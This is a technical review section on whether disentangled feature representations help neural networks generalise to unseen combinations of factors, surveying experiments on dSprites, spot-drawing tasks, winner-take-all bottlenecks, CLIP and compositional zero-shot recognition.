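Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on the squared distances between several feature vectors. Minimising the loss as written pulls the vectors together, although they describe it as separating them. This version also beat the ordinary model on unfamiliar text, scoring 89.2% on the sentiment test. If the formula is correct, making parts of the representation more alike helped nearly as much as the penalty meant to make them independent.

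## Evidence on new combinations and unfamiliar inputs

Someone who has seen blue squares and red hearts can recognise a blue heart. Researchers call this ability combinatorial generalisation, and many expected neural networks with disentangled features to have it. If one feature stores shape and another stores colour, a blue heart is only a new combination of familiar values.

But separate features do not settle what a model does with the new pairing. Suppose a model predicts some quantity f from shape and colour, and its training set contains red squares, blue squares and red hearts. If shape and colour make separate contributions to f, then

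f(heart, blue) = f(heart, red) + f(square, blue) − f(square, red).

A model that lets shape and colour interact can fit the same three examples and still make any prediction for the blue heart. The prediction therefore depends on the form of the model as well as its features. A linear model can use rotated features equally well, so the choice of axes does not matter for it.

Leaving out a combination also makes the factors dependent in the training data. If the three remaining kinds of picture are equally common, shape and colour each have an entropy of 0.918 bits and their joint entropy is 1.585 bits, so their total correlation (TC) is 0.25 bits. A TC penalty then discourages features that track shape and colour, as it did for height and foot length.

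### Missing combinations and missing values

Testing a model on a new combination of familiar values is different from testing it on a value it has never seen. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021), Montero, Ludwig and colleagues separated three tests, which worked as follows on dSprites.

- **Recombination-to-element** removes one narrow combination of all five factors. Montero and colleagues divided each factor into three ranges, which gives 243 combinations, and removed one of them: small ellipses at the lower right, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees.
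- **Recombination-to-range** removes every combination of some factors. They removed all squares from the right half of the picture, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
- **Extrapolation** removes part of a factor's range. They removed everything on the right half.

The extrapolation test uses values outside the training range, so the model cannot solve it by recombining familiar ones. A feature can track position perfectly between 0 and 0.5, but nothing in the training data determines how the decoder should treat 0.8. Montero and colleagues therefore do not count extrapolation as combinatorial generalisation, and they say that even compositional features may be inadequate for it.

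The experiments measured how well trained VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs reconstructed the missing images. They also included a decoder trained with the true factor values as input. Every model passed the recombination-to-element test, whatever its disentanglement score, and failed the other two. The decoder given the true factors had a lower reconstruction loss than the rest but still could not reconstruct the missing squares. Results on 3D Shapes were similar.

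When the models failed, entangled ones tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. Montero and colleagues concluded that all the models relied on overall similarity to the training images, which is enough when only one narrow combination is missing.

Training a decoder to reconstruct images might not be enough for it to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues added a harder task. The model receives two images and an instruction to copy one property from the second to the first. The table gives the reconstruction loss (negative log-likelihood; lower is better).

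| Test | Disentanglement score | Loss on training images | Loss on missing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination-to-range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

### Errors in the encoder

When an autoencoder produces the wrong image, the error comes from either the encoder or the decoder. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the features to find out which. They used the property-copying task because it produced highly disentangled features, with alignment scores typically above 0.95. They then removed squares on the right from dSprites, pill shapes in half of the colours from 3D Shapes, and cylinders in the upper positions from the robot-arm pictures.

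The encoders incorrectly encoded combinations missing from the training data, usually placing them near familiar ones. The models often got the position or colour right but the shape wrong, for example by turning a square into an ellipse.

An encoder trained directly on the true factor values still gave wrong values for combinations missing from its training data, even though it had one output for each factor and its outputs were therefore disentangled on the training images. Montero and colleagues also froze a decoder trained on every combination and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing, and the encoder again failed on the missing ones.

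### Factors that change the same pixels

The models did succeed when the factors in the missing combination affected separate parts of the picture. When the training images left out rooms that paired one range of floor colours with one range of wall colours, the models could still encode and draw those rooms. They could also combine a familiar shape and a familiar background colour that they had not seen together. These cases come close to meeting the strictest condition of Matthes and colleagues, that different factors change different pixels.

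A row of four pixels shows why shape and position are harder. The shape is either a dot (one lit pixel) or a bar (two), on the left or the right. The left dot is 1000, the left bar is 1100 and the right dot is 0010. Adding separate contributions, as in the formula above, gives 0010 + 1100 − 1000 = 0110 for the right bar, but the correct picture is 0011. The effect of changing the shape depends on its position, so the model has to learn a rule for combining the two factors.

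An earlier success fits this explanation only partly. A decoder designed to separate position from appearance had produced circles in the middle of the picture after training on images with none there, and Montero and colleagues reproduced that result. Horizontal and vertical position change the same pixels, so sharing pixels does not always prevent generalisation. Adding shape as a third factor made the problem harder, and the same design failed when they used triangles and squares and left out only squares in the middle.

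CascadeVAE, which infers both discrete and continuous features, also failed on the missing squares. Discrete features might have suited shape better than continuous ones, because shape takes a few unrelated values. This result comes from one model on one data set and does not rule out other discrete designs.

The choice of training data may matter more. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested models that divide a picture into objects, and one of them could reconstruct even novel shapes after training on a new data set.

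### Other models and more realistic images

Reconstructing images is a demanding test, and a classifier may not need to do it. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches by how accurately they predicted the factors. According to Montero and colleagues, the models had moderate success on some artificial data sets, such as 3D Shapes, but did much worse on more realistic images and harder splits. The failures therefore extend beyond VAEs and image reconstruction.

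In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2020), Dittadi and colleagues used a data set of a million simulated pictures of a robot and more than 1,800 photographs of the real one (also described in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, 2023). They trained predictors on some conditions and tested them on factor values left out of training and on the photographs. Predictions under new conditions were generally better when the features were more disentangled.

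This is the most favourable of the early results, but it supports matching features to the factors more than making features independent. The seven factors were partly correlated, so features that matched them perfectly would have been dependent on one another. The result is also a correlation across models, which may differ in other ways.

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel compared disentangled features with discrete codes in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022). The codes came from "emergent languages", in which one network describes an image in a sequence of symbols and another interprets it. They kept the test combinations out of the unsupervised training as well, then trained predictors on the features with only a few labels. Stronger pressure to disentangle led to worse generalisation, while the emergent languages generalised well. The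 comparison favours discrete codes over independent features, but sequences of symbols also differ from a VAE's features in other ways, so discreteness alone may not explain the result.

### How a decoder mixes separate inputs

The decoder failed even with the true factors as input, which raises the question of what a network does with its features. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies this question with a much simpler task. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, and has to draw a blurred spot at that position on an N × N image. The training set includes every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in a square region in the middle of the image.

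Separate neurons carried x and y, so the inputs were disentangled by construction. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of encoding each coordinate, including one neuron per value and a single neuron whose activity rises with the value. With every encoding, the network largely failed in the missing region and drew several spots instead of one.

The extra spots came from memorised images. For a missing position (x, y), the network roughly added together training images with the same x and training images with the same y. Liang and colleagues describe the pattern with a similarity measure,

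K = κₓ + κ_y − κₓκ_y,

where κₓ is 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κ_y does the same for y. K is 1 whenever either coordinate matches. A correct drawing requires both.

They also followed the two coordinates through the network. Let gₓₓ and g_yy measure how strongly a layer responds to small changes in x and y, and let gₓ_y measure how far the two responses overlap. Their score is

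1 − |gₓ_y| / (|gₓₓ| + |g_yy|).

The score is 1 if the two changes move the layer's activity in perpendicular directions and 0.5 if they have identical effects. It fell with depth, so the layers after the disentangled input mixed the coordinates again.

### Forcing the network to draw each factor

Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One gives each value of x and each value of y its own N × N map inside the network, and training penalises complicated maps. One penalty is based on splitting each map into patterns, each the product of a column and a row. If pattern n has a share pₙ of the map's total squared strength, the penalty is proportional to −Σₙ pₙ ln pₙ, which is 0 for a single pattern and 0.69 for two equal ones. Another penalty discourages variation along the rows and columns, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual positions.

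With both penalties, the maps came to resemble stripes and the network could draw spots in the missing region. Without them, the network had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on missing ones. The penalty on variation accounted for most of the effect, but used alone it raised the error on familiar positions.

The other remedy changes the training data by adding pictures of vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows one coordinate without the other. A spot is the product of two stripes:

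exp(−[(i − x)² + (j − y)²] / 2s²) = exp(−(i − x)² / 2s²) · exp(−(j − y)² / 2s²),

where (i, j) is a pixel and s is the width of the blur. A network that can draw both stripes only has to multiply them. Networks trained on stripes alone added them and drew a cross in the missing region, but including some spots from elsewhere in the picture taught them to draw a spot there.

The stripes also reduced the amount of data needed. For networks trained only on spots, the number of images needed to place 90% of spots correctly grew roughly as N³, where N is the width of the picture. With stripes, the total grew in proportion to N. Doubling the width therefore required about eight times as many images without stripes and twice as many with them.

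The inputs were equally disentangled in the successes and the failures, so the difference came from how the network learned to use them. Stripes provide extra supervision because they show the effect of each factor alone. They are easy to make for two coordinates, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for shape, because any drawn square has a position. Liang and colleagues call their task a toy one and do not claim that the remedies work everywhere.

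In *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) build the separation into the network's operations instead. They represent an object as a sum of bindings, O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ, where the vector rⱼ stands for a role such as colour and fⱼ for its value, such as red. The role vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so multiplying O by the colour role returns only the colour. On the property-copying task, one such layer had a lower loss on combinations missing from training than one layer of ordinary attention or a residual network. The advantage remained when they added a component that mixed two factors. But the layer received the true factors directly, so the experiment did not test the encoder, where Montero and colleagues had found errors.

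### Rotating the features

Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, tested axis alignment more directly. Their method learns to predict each feature from each word. The word "red", for example, gives confident predictions for the colour features but uncertain ones for shape. To find a "red metal ball", the method combines the three words' predictions, giving more weight to confident ones, and picks the object whose features are closest to the result.

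Liu and Cao used toy data in which three features give the amounts of red, green and blue, a fourth gives the material and a fifth the shape. They left six combinations out of training and rotated the features by angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as the angle approached 45 degrees and recovered as it approached 90, where each feature again represents one property.

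A smaller example shows how rotating the axes can make predictions less accurate. Colour and material are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target object has both equal to 1. On the original axes, each word determines one coordinate, so the prediction is exactly right at (1, 1), and the nearest wrong object is 2 away. After a 45-degree rotation, the target is at (1.41, 0), but neither word determines either coordinate. Averaging the two words' predictions gives (0.71, 0), which is 0.71 from the target and 1.58 from the nearest wrong objects. The target is still the closest object, but there is less room for error.

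Rotation changes the TC in this example too, from zero to 1 bit, so a fall in accuracy could come from losing either alignment or independence. Liu and Cao also used three colour features, which are strongly dependent even before rotation because a red object is not green or blue. The method still worked best on the unrotated features, which supports alignment as the explanation, for a method that reads one feature at a time.

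The choice of method mattered even when the features were fully separate. On object descriptions from two simulated environments, Liu and Cao's method identified all the missing combinations. A small network that was trained on the same features but encoded the whole description at once identified only 68.8% and 57.9%.

### Winner-take-all features

In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) make the features discrete. Near the end of their network, the neurons form groups called heads. In each head, the most active neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0. The network uses these outputs to predict the answers to many tasks at once.

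A theorem shows that if the network solves enough sufficiently varied tasks perfectly, each head represents one factor and each neuron one of its values, up to reordering. The theorem assumes that the heads match the factors in number and size. Solving the tasks perfectly requires each true value's indicator, which is 1 or 0, to be a linear function of the heads' outputs. If two heads both affected that indicator, some combination of winning neurons would give it a value other than 0 or 1. Since every combination occurs, only one head can affect it.

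Gutheil and colleagues tested the idea on five factors with 5,400 possible combinations. A random network mixed the factors into 100 numbers. They trained on 50 tasks and gave each head more neurons than it needed. Four of five runs solved the tasks perfectly, and all four separated the factors. A softer version, in which several neurons in a head could be partly active, did not separate them.

They then trained classifiers on a new task, using either the winner-take-all features or the raw mixed numbers. The table gives the AUROC on test examples and the number of training examples.

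| Missing from the classifier's training | Winner-take-all features | Raw mixed input |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen combinations | 0.993 (100 examples) | 0.973 (4,400 examples) |
| One pair of values | 0.987 (100 examples) | 0.917 (4,400 examples) |
| All but one value of an irrelevant factor | 0.999 (1,080 examples) | 0.864 (1,080 examples) |

On a version of dSprites with coloured shapes, the winner-take-all features scored above 0.999 on an unseen pair with 1,000 examples, and raw pixels scored 0.938.

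The encoder greatly reduced the number of labels needed for the new task, but it had already been trained on 50 other tasks with inputs from every combination. Only the new classifier was trained without the missing pair. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an encoder can handle combinations missing from its own training, which is where Montero and colleagues' encoders failed. The classifier trained on the raw input also scored only 0.917 on its own training examples, so its low test score partly reflects difficulty learning the task, as well as difficulty with the new pair.

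The comparison does not isolate the effect of discreteness either. A network with ordinary continuous features, trained on the same 50 tasks, might have done as well as the winner-take-all network. The results are the strongest evidence for the benefit of supervision from many tasks. They give little evidence that independence between individual features helps, because neurons in the same head exclude one another and so are not independent.

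### CLIP and compositional zero-shot recognition

CLIP is a large model trained on 400 million examples to match pictures with captions. It is hard to test on new combinations because its training data probably include most ordinary ones. Liu and Cao rendered simple objects and set aside red cubes, blue cylinders and green spheres. Without further training, CLIP identified 97% of these and 94% of the other objects. Their own method scored 99% and 100%, respectively, but it had trained on other pictures from the same set.

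Further training on a limited set of combinations can make a model less accurate on other combinations. Liu and Cao cite Lewis and colleagues, who fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of simple objects and saw its accuracy on combinations missing from the fine-tuning data fall from 92.4% to 78.5%.

Compositional zero-shot recognition studies the same problem in photographs. A model trains on pairs such as "red apple" and "green banana", then has to recognise a "green apple". In *FlowComposer* (2026), He, Li and Chen examined Troika, a method that adds modules to CLIP to extract separate features for the attribute and the object. They removed these modules and retrained the rest. The table gives the harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar and new pairs, which is high only when both accuracies are high. The last two columns show how often the attribute features alone predict the object, compared with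 random guessing.

| Photographs | With separating modules | Without | Object predicted from attribute features | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (MIT-States) | 39.2 | 36.8 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Shoes (UT-Zappos) | 55.4 | 51.4 | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| Varied scenes (C-GQA) | 29.7 | 28.0 | 2.4% | 0.05% |

The modules helped on all three data sets, but they also add trainable layers, so some of the gain may come from extra capacity. The separation comes from labels, since each training picture is labeled with both its attribute and its object. The ablation therefore supports supervised separation but does not test a penalty on statistical dependence.

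He and colleagues treat the last two columns as evidence of imperfect disentanglement. Some of this leakage would remain even with perfect features, because attributes and objects are related, so that something ripe, for example, is likely to be a fruit.

FlowComposer learns to move a picture's features towards the text embeddings of its attribute and its object, then combines the two movements. On the shoes, it recognised up to 74.9% of new pairs, while a version that learned a single movement for each whole pair reached only 60.1%. The two were almost equal on familiar pairs, at 71.1% and 70.0%. He and colleagues also tried using the leaked information as an extra training signal instead of removing it. Without the part that combines the movements, this raised the harmonic mean on the shoes from 55.1 to 56.3, but in the full system it added only 0.1.
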